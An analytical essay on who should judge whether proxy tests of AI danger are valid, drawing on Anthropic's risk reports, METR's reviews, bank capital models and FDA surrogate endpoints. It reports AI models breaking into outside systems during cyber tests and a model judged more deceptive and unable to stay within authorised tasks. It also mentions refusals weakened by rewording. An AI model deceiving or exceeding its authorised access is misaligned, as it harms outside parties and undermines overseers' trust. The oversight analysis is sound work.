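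The choice among these depends on eight criteria listed in the body of the memo, although its abstract mentions nine. Four concern the risk: how specialised the necessary knowledge is, whether the work requires classified information, how urgent the test is, and how well the test maker's incentives match the public's interest in preventing the harm. The other four concern the method: how much access to the model it requires, what it costs, what technical skills it requires, and how easily someone else can verify that the test works.

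Thurnherr and colleagues apply the criteria in two steps. They first identify the bodies capable of building the test, ruling out any without the necessary skills, money, access or security clearance. They then choose the most suitable of these by speed and independence. If a capable body has a conflict of interest, the government should ask whether it could detect a test that didn't work, and how long that would take. A test of whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced bioweapons might require secret information and deep access to the model, so the memo assigns it to government institutes. For a test of whether a model helps people using unclassified biology, the memo suggests funding several third parties and perhaps also requiring companies to build tests that others can verify.

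Verifiability is the closest the memo comes to the question of validity, and it assumes that a public body can tell whether a test works, which is the hard part with biological weapons. According to the memo, designing a study with human participants should be fairly cheap. That may be true, but finding out what a test's results mean can cost much more than designing it. The trial by Hong and colleagues took eight weeks of laboratory work and was still too small to give a clear answer. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* ranks such studies above question-and-answer tests as evidence of biological risk. Thurnherr and colleagues do not say who should pay for the stronger evidence, or who should rule when a company and a government disagree about whether a test works.

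Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, divide an audit into developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. They compare who does each step in nine regulated fields, eight in the United States and one, large online platforms, in the European Union. They then rate each field on factors including four that make up what they call criticality: the potential harm to outsiders, the uncertainty of the risks, the cost of verifying a company's claims, and the sensitivity of the information.

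Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where criticality was high. In aviation they are heavily involved in all three stages. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies judge only the auditors. From this Stein and colleagues derive a three-step logic:

1. Decide how critical the audit is. A critical audit needs a public body or an auditor that a public body appoints. Letting a company choose its own auditor is reasonable only when people understand the risks well and the procedure is standardised.
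2. Ask who has, or could efficiently build, the staff, skills and access. A large number of audits that involve little sensitive information favours private firms.
3. Choose the type of auditor whose strengths fit the first two answers.

For advanced AI, they recommend that public bodies take a direct part in critical-risk tests that require access to a model's inner workings. Private firms under public oversight could handle audits of company governance, most security audits and standard benchmarks.

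To estimate how many people direct involvement would require, Stein and colleagues scaled the auditing staff of US public bodies to the size of the American generative AI industry, then about $25 billion. They got 100–200 people using medical devices as the model, 600–900 using aviation, and 1,250–2,000 using cybersecurity at nuclear plants, and concluded that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds. The order of magnitude is useful for planning, but the estimates span a factor of twenty, and the nuclear figure is scaled up from a staff of about 40. Stein and colleagues call the numbers rough and note that an industry's size may not match its demand for audits.

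A more basic limit is that the study describes who does the auditing and, as Stein and colleagues say, does not measure whether the auditing works. The fact that public bodies certify aircraft is therefore only weak evidence that they should certify AI models. In their example of a benchmark audit, "judging" covers only the model's performance, after the auditor has chosen and run the benchmarks. Matching the benchmark to the purpose of the audit is part of developing the method, a stage in which they expect every type of auditor to take part, so the power to accept a proxy is not assigned to any one of them.

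### The rule in educational testing

In educational testing, the 2014 edition of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, issued jointly by three American professional associations, makes validation the shared responsibility of test makers and test users. Makers must supply evidence and a rationale for every use they recommend, and warn people about likely uses that nobody has validated. Users are ultimately responsible for weighing that evidence in their own setting, and must supply their own evidence for any conclusion the maker has not supported. For example, a school with good evidence for using a maths exam to place pupils in courses can't assume the exam is also fit for evaluating their teachers.

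The rule is sensible when applied to the VCT. SecureBio would have to show that the test measures practical virology knowledge. A company or government that went further and took a low score to mean that a model needs no safeguards would have to show that low-scoring models give attackers little help.

The rule works less well when the same organisation makes and uses a test. The *Code of Fair Testing Practices in Education* says that test users include anyone who selects a test or makes decisions based on its scores, and that the roles of making and using a test may overlap. A developer that writes its own tests and uses them to decide on a release has both roles, so neither role provides a check on the other.

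Even when the roles are separate, the rule leaves the final decision to the user, who for AI is usually the developer. A school that misreads an exam has to teach the pupils it misplaced, and an employer has to work with the people it wrongly hired, but a developer that wrongly clears a model may gain sales while other people bear the harm. The rule suits AI better if the "user" is a regulator deciding on behalf of the people at risk, but the regulator must then evaluate the evidence in detail.

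It can do so only if it sees the evidence. NCME's *Testing Standards*, a page by one of the three associations, says the 2014 revision identified a tension between proprietary algorithms and users' need to evaluate them. The problem is worse in AI testing, because publishing the details of a weapons test might help an attacker. But that risk doesn't explain every omission. Ho and Berg describe an Anthropic trial whose threshold for significant extra risk was five times the performance of people with only the internet. Those people scored 25%, so the threshold would seem to require a score of 125%. That could make sense if scores can exceed 100%, but Anthropic did not give the range. The associations are now revising the 2014 edition, and a joint session of AERA and NCME included test users' responsibilities among its topics.

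### When nobody can show validity either way

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. The *Standards* treat a conclusion as unwarranted if the evidence for it is insufficient, even when there is no evidence against it. This rule limits what people may claim but doesn't determine what they should do. If nobody can show that a low score means a model is safe, the score can't be used as evidence, and the model may be safe or dangerous. Someone then has to decide whether the default is to proceed, proceed with limits, or stop.

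The case for proceeding is that weak tests are a poor reason to restrict a useful product. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) warns policymakers against relying on or mandating assessments that lack theoretical validity or rigour, and calls for properly controlled studies and more precise accounts of how AI would increase physical harm. But a test too weak to justify a restriction is usually also too weak to show that a model is safe. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* draws a comparison with early drug approvals, which treated the absence of observed side effects in small trials as evidence of safety.

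When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain weapons capable of mass casualties, so it applied stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3, as a precaution. Ho and Berg thought that existing tests gave no strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make bioweapons, but they still considered the decision largely justified because the danger was plausible. In 2026 Anthropic wrote that models had repeatedly come close to its thresholds without clearly crossing them, and that the science of evaluation could not provide "dispositive answers". It had applied the safeguards in such cases, but its uncertainty made it hard to argue that the rest of the industry should act. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that the company has since committed to keeping at least these protections,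 which include filters, access restrictions and security controls, at its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do.

A simple calculation shows why limits are attractive under uncertainty. Suppose a dangerous model would do harm worth 1,000 units, stopping any model costs 100, and limits cost 10 and prevent 80% of the harm. If the chance that the model is dangerous is *p*, the expected costs are:

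- proceed: 1,000*p*
- proceed with limits: 10 + 200*p*
- stop: 100

Proceeding is best when *p* is below 1.25%, and stopping is best when it is above 45%. Limits are best for values in between, so someone who puts *p* at 2% and someone who puts it at 40% can agree to impose limits without settling whether the test is valid.

This depends on the limits working. If they prevent only 40% of the harm, the range in which they are the best option shrinks to between 2.5% and 15%. "Proceed with limits" therefore relies on a second proxy, the test of the safeguards, which also needs validating. SecureBio found that rewording a request could weaken GPT-5.5's refusals, but it did not systematically test how well the safeguards would withstand a determined user. Such limits also help little with a model whose weights, the numbers that make it work, are free to download, because users can run it without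 the developer's filters.

### Whether developers should have to justify their assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart would make stopping development the default for high-risk systems. They argue that a result supports no conclusion beyond the test itself unless the assumptions described earlier, about threat modelling, proxy tasks and elicitation, are justified. A developer that cites the result as evidence of safety should therefore publish its assumptions, except where publication would be dangerous, and justify them to outside experts. If it doesn't list them or justify them adequately, development should stop. For high-risk systems, they want the assumptions to hold with "very high probability".

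The main objection comes from their own paper, which concedes that nobody can currently justify many of these assumptions, above all for models acting autonomously. Drawing on experience in other safety-critical industries, the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case similarly argued that behavioural tests can't provide the assurance a high-stakes release requires without a look inside the model. A strict standard would therefore fail every developer of high-risk systems, however careful. It would amount to a moratorium and give developers little reward for building a somewhat better test.

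Barnett and Thiergart could accept that consequence and reply that the difficulty of showing a very dangerous technology to be safe is no reason to carry on with it. That reply is fair, but it depends on how great the danger is as well as on how weak the tests are. In the calculation above, stopping was the best option only when the chance of danger exceeded 45%. If the harm were a hundred times greater and nothing else changed, stopping would be best above 0.45%. People who agree entirely about the tests may therefore still disagree about a moratorium because they differ about the size of the catastrophe.

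The duty to declare assumptions is easier to defend than the duty to stop, and a regulator could adopt the first without the second. Listing assumptions takes little effort and helps challengers see what to examine. The consequence of an unjustified assumption could then depend on the stakes, consistent with the *Standards*, which allow that higher stakes may call for stronger evidence. Barnett and Thiergart themselves want developers to keep running tests whose assumptions they can't justify, because the results are informative even when they don't establish safety.

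A practical reason to put the burden on developers is also that they have the model and most of the evidence. Buck describes the incentives that assessors create when they score a secretive company. If they score it on their best guess, it gains by staying silent whenever it is doing worse than outsiders suppose. If they give it a bad score for its silence, it has a reason to disclose, but the score no longer reflects how dangerous they think it is. AI Lab Watch, a project that rates AI companies, marked Google down on security partly because Google had disclosed little, and some people at Google DeepMind then found the ratings less credible. Assessors could avoid some of this trouble by reporting "not shown to be safe" and "shown to be dangerous" as separate verdicts, even where both lead to the same restriction.

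## Developers as judges of their own tests

Developers already hold most of the powers involved in validating a proxy. The case for leaving the final judgement with them is that they know their models best, have the data and staff, can act before release, and carry the responsibility if something goes wrong. All four premises are at least partly true, but they don't establish that developers should have the final judgement.

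### The case for developers

A developer knows how it trained a model, can inspect the model's internal states, and can try tools that outsiders don't have. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on speeding up kernels, the low-level programs that do an AI chip's calculations, its standard scaffolding produced a best speedup of 190 times, and an experimental scaffold produced one of 427 times. An evaluator with only the standard tools would have understated the model's ability by more than half. But outsiders sometimes get better results from a model than anyone had before, as happened with GPT-4 Turbo on software flaws. Knowing a model also doesn't give an AI company special insight into dangers such as what stops amateurs from making viruses, and the Virology Capabilities Test came from a biosecurity organisation.

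Developers also have most of the relevant records, but they may not have examined them. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors converse with its models and rate them. About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The same setting turned off both the blocking and the logging. Anthropic later searched the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse. But its February risk report had overlooked these platforms, and in August the company raised its assessment of the risk at the time of that report from "very low" to "low".

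Anthropic was also slow to notice that its models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The earliest incident, in April 2026, went unnoticed for about three months. The company began reviewing its transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, according to a letter from the office of US Rep. Casar.

Speed is a stronger argument for letting developers judge their own tests. Only the developer has the model before release, and some dangers begin even earlier, when employees start using it. A judge who needs three months can't stop a launch planned for next week. But outsiders can work quickly if a company gives them access. SecureBio, for example, had only eight days with the unreleased versions of GPT-5.5. Developers also review models less thoroughly when they hurry. Anthropic now reviews a model's risks before using it widely inside the company, but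 the blogger thezvi (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that this review is much shorter than the one before public release and relies mostly or entirely on tests of earlier versions of the model.

The last premise is that whoever answers for a decision should control it. If an auditor had the final word, a developer could blame the auditor when a model did harm. Developers have legal duties and reputations to protect, but a company can't compensate the victims of a pandemic, so its responsibility covers only part of the harm it might cause. Responsibility is a good reason to make the developer produce the evidence and face the consequences of getting it wrong, but it doesn't justify letting the developer decide whether that evidence is good enough.

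### The conflict of interest

A developer profits from finding its own model safe to release. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Hiscott and Hendrycks write for the Center for AI Safety, which led a public statement criticising the company the day before. At that valuation, a delay that cut the company's value by 1% would cost its shareholders $15 billion.

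This can affect the result even if nobody lies. Like the pathologists who read Kociba's slides, evaluators face many borderline choices, and they can find a respectable reason to make the convenient one each time.

Anthropic has acknowledged that its old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached the higher capability thresholds, because doing so would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. GovAI lists this incentive among the company's reasons for rewriting the policy in February 2026. Removing the automatic consequence reduces the temptation to misread a test, but only because the result then has less effect on what the company does.

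The conflict is most dangerous when a developer can choose its proxy after seeing the results. Suppose a company has five tests, each with an independent 20% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model. If the company must name one test in advance, it has a 20% chance of wrongly clearing the model, but if it can rely on any test the model passes, that chance rises to 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

Anthropic stopped committing to prespecified tests in October 2024. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the reasons that fixed tests may miss new risks or be stricter than the danger warrants, and that the best tests change too often for the board to approve them beforehand. These are good reasons to add tests freely, but they don't explain why a company couldn't announce, before running each new test, which results would change its decision.

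Developers can also change their thresholds. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" attackers. Since May 2026 it has covered models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to The Next Web, Anthropic wrote in August that its models may give relevant attackers significant extra help but do not meet the new threshold. Anthropic says the new wording better tracks the threat it is worried about, which may be true. But when the same company tests the model and sets the threshold, outsiders have trouble telling whether a new threshold is more accurate or just more lenient.

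thezvi expects AI companies to find a way around a threshold that a model crosses harmlessly, and also to act on an obvious danger that no threshold covers. That is a fairly generous view of their judgement, but thezvi would still like them to honour thresholds that seem silly in a particular case, because companies rushing to release a model tend to rationalise.

### The survey of 16 employees

Automated AI research is the danger that developers should be best at judging, since it concerns their own employees' jobs. In the February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic called AI research the domain it understands best. AI systems able to do research and development without people could speed up progress enough to upset the balance of power between countries, or could cause catastrophic harm if they had dangerous goals. Anthropic judged the risk of such a catastrophe to be very low,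 arguing that Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, was not close to fully automating AI research. The company used AI research as an early proxy for research in other fields.

Most of Anthropic's automated tests were saturated, so they gave little support to its argument that the model was not equivalent to an entry-level researcher. The model had passed Anthropic's thresholds on most tasks in one set. On a second set, a score below 0.6 would have ruled out equivalence, but the model scored 0.61. Anthropic described its case as "more tenuous than for any previous model" and wrote that it rested mainly on a staff survey.

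In the survey, 16 members of technical staff judged whether, with better scaffolding and tools, the model had more than a 50% chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Five at first gave answers that implied it did. Anthropic contacted all five, partly because several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with help. It concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The risk report stated that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR later reviewed the report and arrived at a different count.

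| Answer | At first | As Anthropic reported it | As METR counted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely within three months | 11 | 16 | 15 |
| Likely within three months | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Already possible | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Never answered directly | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Anthropic had not decided in advance how many positive answers would count as crossing the threshold. It would have expected "many" from staff in most or all parts of the company, so even five out of 16 might not have been enough. Its earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users of its models, but this one deliberately included people from general research and infrastructure. Anthropic reasoned that heavy users might have jobs that are unusually easy to automate, but admitted that people need a lot of experience with a model to judge it well. Staff estimated that the model raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of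 100%, lower than in the earlier surveys.

To its credit, Anthropic did not treat the survey as conclusive. It wrote that the model was in a "gray zone" and published a separate report on the risk of sabotage, although its policy required one only for models that had crossed the threshold.

### What METR found

METR published its assessment in May 2026. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found that the evidence in the report was inadequate to establish it. METR graded its objections as minor, significant or critical. A significant objection creates real uncertainty about a claim without overturning the main conclusion, and METR raised four:

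- **The answers were too coarse.** The lowest probability anyone could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 people had put the chance at 40%, Anthropic could have reported exactly the same result.
- **People are poor judges of how AI affects their work.** METR based this on its own randomised trial of experienced programmers in 2025, who believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.
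- **The early proxy lacked an argument.** METR thought it likely that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, but Anthropic had offered no evidence comparing them.
- **Ruling out full automation isn't enough.** If AI ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction of research, progress could still accelerate dramatically.

The last objection is the most serious, because it would stand even if the survey had been perfect. The second leaves open whether the survey overstated or understated the model's abilities. The programmers in METR's trial overestimated how much AI helped them, so a similar error among Anthropic's staff would have made the model look more capable than it was. But METR was especially doubtful that people could judge what better tools might get out of a model they had hardly used, and those estimates could be too high or too low.

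METR considered the small sample, the survey's title and wording, and the follow-up to be minor problems. Staff could see from the title and wording that Anthropic would use their answers to rule the threshold in or out, and the questions were about abilities "we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk, and people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a direct conversation. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but it had only summaries of the conversations.

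METR agreed with the conclusion largely because of evidence from elsewhere. It had run its own tests of how long a software task Opus 4.6 could complete, and the model had been in public use for months without credible reports that it was automating any dangerous field. Anthropic also privately shared examples of the model's mistakes and details of how staff used it, which METR found helpful but insufficient without the outside evidence. If METR had needed to rely on the original report alone, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

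Months of uneventful public use can reassure people only after a model is released. Anthropic did not have that evidence when it released the model in February, so it had to rely on the survey far more than was justified.

METR wrote two versions of its review, and the second took account of two corrections it expected Anthropic to make. Anthropic would disclose that a respondent had never directly answered the question, a miscount METR had rated a significant issue in its original review. It would also specify that the question assumed only "modest" improvements in scaffolding. These corrections would make the report more accurate but would not answer the four objections above.

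By August, Anthropic had added a more informative test, CoBench, which measures how often a model can diagnose the root cause of problems that the company's staff have already solved. According to thezvi, an unreleased model called Model 2 scored 62.8%, and Anthropic estimated that a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. Unlike the survey, CoBench lets readers see how far a model is from that level. But the 85% is Anthropic's own estimate, and the company removed tasks that an earlier model could do reliably, so the score isn't the share of all the company's problems that Model 2 can diagnose.

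### Why a correct conclusion doesn't validate a proxy

A staff survey is evidence that a model can't do a task only if the results would probably have been different had the model been able to do it. Similarly, a smoke alarm with a dead battery is silent whether or not there is a fire, so its silence is not evidence that there is no fire.

Suppose the other evidence puts the chance that a model has a dangerous ability at 10%, and a staff survey gives a reassuring result 95% of the time when the model lacks the ability. If the survey gives a reassuring result only 5% of the time when the model has the ability, that result lowers the chance from 10% to 0.6%. If coarse answers and selective follow-up raise that 5% to 60%, the same result lowers the chance only to 6.6%. The second survey is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, even if that conclusion is true.

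Nobody knows the real figures for Anthropic's survey. Finding out would require giving it to staff who had used a model that met the threshold, or at least checking whether staff answers reflected differences between weaker and stronger models. Without such a check, the survey's apparent success with Opus 4.6 is a poor reason to trust it for the next model, which may meet the threshold.

### Checks inside the companies

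Developers have adopted rules to limit their own discretion. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, must also approve the risk report if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on arguing that its models add little to the danger from competitors' models.

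Outside review is required only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and is so heavily redacted that outsiders can't meaningfully assess its conclusion. A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost or has contributed to a doubling in the pace of AI progress. The trust, the board, the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer can each declare that a report is that heavily redacted.

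Version 3.2, which took effect on 29 April 2026, gave the trust the power to request an outside review of any risk report and to approve or reject Anthropic's choice of reviewers. Reviewers must have relevant expertise, reasons to be candid and no financial interest in the company. Version 3.4, in force since July, keeps these rules. Reviewers have about 30 days to comment and can publish what they like, as long as they protect confidential information.

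The February report would not have triggered a compulsory review, because Opus 4.6 was well below the "highly capable" threshold and METR found no specific redactions in the section it examined. That section relied heavily on unpublished evidence, which included the missing survey answer. The compulsory review rule covers information that Anthropic removes from a report, but not necessarily information it never included. METR found the error only because Anthropic volunteered for a review and answered METR's questions.

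The August report received a partial outside review. The trust had not requested one when Anthropic published the report on 14 August, as thezvi and The Next Web noted, but METR did review the section on misalignment, the risk that models pursue harmful aims of their own. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) described this work as relatively lightweight and based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Because the review covered only one section, it is not evidence for Anthropic's claims about biology or automated research.

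The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also includes a review by Claude. According to The Next Web, Anthropic gave a copy of its Mythos 5 model access to internal messages, documents and code, and the model finished the review in 24 minutes. It acknowledged its conflict of interest, called the section it reviewed candid overall, and criticised one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic called the criticisms fair but published the report without fully addressing them. Such a review can catch omissions quickly, though it can't settle whether Claude is trustworthy.

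OpenAI and Google DeepMind also keep the final decision inside the company. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board can overrule it. Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company's safety cases go to internal governance bodies. Outsiders may contribute tests or opinions under both frameworks, but neither requires an outsider to accept the evidence before release. Companies have sometimes gone further than their rules require. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the danger from AI agents inside the companies.

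GovAI's remark that Anthropic will "effectively be grading its own homework" therefore applies to the other developers too. But a developer's own tests can still lead it to hold back a model. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters. Reuters also cited a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

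This is good evidence that internal tests can bind a developer, but it concerns a model that failed. It is harder to tell whether a model that passes is safe, and a company that acts on bad results may still accept good ones too easily. Acting on the failure also had limited consequences for OpenAI, since it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. To learn how binding the tests were, outsiders would need to know whether OpenAI gave the later model the same tests and held it to the same standard.

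### Banks that measured their own risk

Banks have a longer record of judging themselves. They must fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, known as capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers default. Capital is expensive, so banks prefer to hold less of it. The international Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, let banks use their own models of how likely each borrower was to default to calculate how much capital they needed. The argument, much like the one for AI developers, was that a bank knows its borrowers better than a regulator does. Supervisors had to approve each model before a bank could use it.

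In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) tested how this worked using records of individual loans in Germany. Banks switched to their own models one portfolio at a time, so the same bank could have some loans under its own models and others under the regulator's standard formula at the same time. Many companies also borrowed from several banks. Behn and colleagues could therefore compare loans under the two systems while accounting for differences between banks and between borrowers.

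The banks' models predicted default rates that were 0.5 to 1 percentage points too low. With an error of that size, a predicted default rate of 1% would mean an actual rate of 1.5–2%. Loans made under the banks' own models defaulted more often than loans under the standard formula, yet banks held less capital against them. The underestimates were larger at banks that had more to gain from them.

Banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that they knew the loans were riskier than their models implied. If so, they did know more than the regulator, but they used that knowledge to set prices while reporting a lower estimate of risk. An AI developer could similarly judge a model's risks accurately in private and still publish a proxy that makes the model look safer.

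The comparison with banks is imperfect, mostly in ways that make AI harder to judge. Loans default every year, so researchers can eventually check a bank's predictions against thousands of outcomes. Checking a developer's estimate of catastrophic risk that way would require catastrophes to happen. The incentives also differ. A bank saves money on every loan whose risk it understates, while many people at AI companies are sincerely worried about the dangers, which may make them more honest judges than a bank's capital department. The GPT-6.1 Astra decision is some evidence for that, but the survey shows that sincere people can still produce weak evidence.

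Supervisors let banks keep their own models but limited how far the models could reduce required capital. In 2017 the Basel Committee, which writes the international rules, agreed that a bank's own models could not bring its total risk-weighted assets, the figure that determines its required capital, below 72.5% of what the standard formulas would give. If the formulas give €100 billion and the bank's models give €50 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion. The committee also stopped banks from using their own models for some risks that were especially hard to model. The European Central Bank carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks between 2016 and 2021, and its findings increased the banks' risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion, or 12%.

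Under a floor for AI, a developer could use its own tests to justify stronger safeguards at any time, but not to go below a minimum set by someone else. For example, when Opus 4.6 scored above the line meant to rule out danger, the safeguards for that threshold would have applied by default. Anthropic could still have run its survey, but it would have had to convince an outsider that the answers justified lifting the safeguards.

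## Regulators as judges: the record in medicines and car emissions

Bank supervisors could set a floor because the law gave them authority over every bank. A legislature could give an AI regulator similar authority. People disagree about how many useful models to hold back to avoid one dangerous release, and the regulator could be given the right to decide on their behalf. A regulator can also demand evidence. METR learned of the missing survey answer only because Anthropic had volunteered for a review, whereas a regulator could have required the company to hand over every response. People who think a regulator has decided badly can go to court or press the legislature to change the regulator's powers.

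Applying one rule to every company also removes a penalty for openness. In *Elliot Jones on the Importance and Current Limitations of AI Testing* (Frazier, Jones and Patja, 2024), Jones, a researcher at the Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain, points out that a company that volunteers its model for government testing may have its faults exposed while competitors with the same faults keep theirs private. If every company has to take part, none looks worse just for taking part.

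The usual objections to letting regulators judge proxies are that they know less than the companies they oversee, revise their rules slowly and give in to political pressure. They can also come to serve the industry they regulate, a problem known as capture. And once a regulator sets an official test, companies may learn to pass it without reducing the danger. Medicines and car emissions are good cases for weighing these objections, because regulators in both fields relied on proxies for years and researchers later checked those proxies against real outcomes.

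### A laboratory result in place of a healthier patient

Patients want a drug that helps them feel better, function better or live longer. Measuring that can take years, so drug companies often measure a surrogate endpoint, such as a blood test or scan result, that they expect to predict the benefit. Blood pressure works well as a surrogate because many trials of different drugs have found that lowering it reduces strokes. A company can therefore test a new blood pressure drug on fewer people, without waiting for some of them to have strokes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) based 45% of its new drug approvals between 2010 and 2012 on surrogates, according to its *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development*.

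The FDA sorts surrogates by the strength of the evidence behind them. A candidate surrogate is still under study. A validated one has a clear biological rationale and strong clinical data, and can support ordinary approval. Surrogates that are "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit fall between the two, with a good rationale but too little clinical data. These can support accelerated approval, a faster route for drugs that treat serious diseases. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to test whether patients benefit, often while the drug is on sale. Neither federal law nor the FDA defines "reasonably likely", as the HHS Office of Inspector General's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025) notes, so officials have to decide how much uncertainty to tolerate.

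The FDA accepts a surrogate for a particular context of use. Its *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval* lists each surrogate with a disease, a group of patients and a type of drug, and the agency still decides case by case whether it suits a new product. For example, a company can use bone density to show that a drug treats osteoporosis in men, but only after showing that the drug prevents spinal fractures in postmenopausal women. The FDA updates the table every six months, and it stops accepting a surrogate for accelerated approval if confirmatory trials fail to find the expected benefit. But the table doesn't show how strong the evidence for each surrogate is, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope* recommends that the agency correct this.

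### The heart drugs that raised deaths

People who have had a heart attack often develop extra heartbeats, and those who do are more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs suppress the extra beats, and doctors prescribed them widely because they believed the drugs would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested that belief by counting deaths.

The researchers recruited 2,309 people who had at least six extra beats an hour and few or no symptoms. They first looked for a drug that suppressed each person's extra beats, and found one for 1,727 people (75%). They then randomly assigned only these people to keep taking an active drug or to take a placebo. The surrogate had therefore already improved on treatment for everyone in this comparison.

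The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the results after an average of ten months. Of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide, 56 had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo (3.0%), or about one extra death for every 22 people treated. The drugs should have prevented non-fatal cardiac arrests and deaths from irregular heartbeats, but 33 patients on the drugs had one or the other, compared with nine on the placebo. The researchers stopped testing these two drugs and continued with a third, moricizine. According to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, they ended that study early too, partly because too many patients died of cardiac causes in their first two weeks on the drug.

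The extra beats predicted death and the drugs suppressed them, but it was a mistake to infer that suppressing them would prevent death. A developer could make the same mistake by training a model to do badly on virology questions and then treating the low score as proof that it could no longer help an attacker. A low score might be reassuring in a model that never learned virology, but it is much weaker evidence of safety in a model trained to produce it.

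The FDA had accepted suppression of extra beats as evidence that such drugs worked. Leefmann (2021), in *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, retells philosopher Bennett Holman's account of how this happened. The agency and drug companies organised a conference to decide whether trials should count deaths or could rely on suppression. Joel Morganroth, the cardiologist who led the expert panel, set the agenda with companies' support. Most speakers favoured suppression, which was cheaper to measure, and Morganroth prevented the critical discussion that other researchers asked for. The FDA accepted the conference's conclusion even though several of its own people acknowledged that suppression did not guarantee a benefit.

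If Holman's account is right, companies captured a decision about validity. They didn't need to falsify any results, because they had influenced which results would count. The US Public Health Service helped to reveal the mistake by funding CAST, but by then doctors had been prescribing the drugs for years.

### Aducanumab

The FDA's most disputed recent decision about a surrogate concerned aducanumab, which Biogen sold as Aduhelm for Alzheimer's disease. People with Alzheimer's have clumps of a protein called amyloid in their brains, and aducanumab removes them. Biogen ran two identically designed trials to test whether the drug slowed mental decline. It stopped both early, after an interim analysis suggested that they would fail. When the remaining data came in, only one trial showed a benefit.

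Biogen took the conflicting results to the FDA and worked with the agency to explain them. In November 2020 the FDA asked its advisory committee of outside experts four questions. Ten members voted that the successful trial could not serve as the primary evidence that the drug worked, and one was uncertain. Five voted that Biogen had strong evidence that the drug affected amyloid, and six were uncertain. The FDA did not ask whether removing amyloid was reasonably likely to help patients.

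In June 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab on exactly that basis. Dunn (2021), the director of the agency's neuroscience office, acknowledged in a memo to the committee's chair, *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer's disease*, that the meeting had not directly discussed accelerated approval. Dunn explained that the committee's doubts had led the agency to reconsider that route. Three committee members resigned in protest.

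The FDA's staff were divided too. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General, two groups of reviewers favoured ordinary approval for the drug, three senior officials favoured accelerated approval, and the statistics office opposed any approval. The statistical reviewer objected that Biogen had designed the trials to measure mental decline, not amyloid, and saw no compelling link between the two. The FDA, rather than Biogen, chose amyloid as the proxy after seeing the trial results.

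The FDA's case for approval was reasonable in some respects. In the successful trial, larger reductions in amyloid went with better outcomes, and the agency thought this consistent with early results from similar drugs. Cavazzoni, who ran the FDA's drug centre, stressed in *FDA’s Decision to Approve New Treatment for Alzheimer’s Disease* that more than 6 million Americans had the disease and that the agency had approved no new kind of treatment since 2003. An urgent need is a good reason to accept weaker evidence, and regulators are supposed to weigh it. But the need for a treatment is not evidence that removing amyloid helps, which the statistician disputed.

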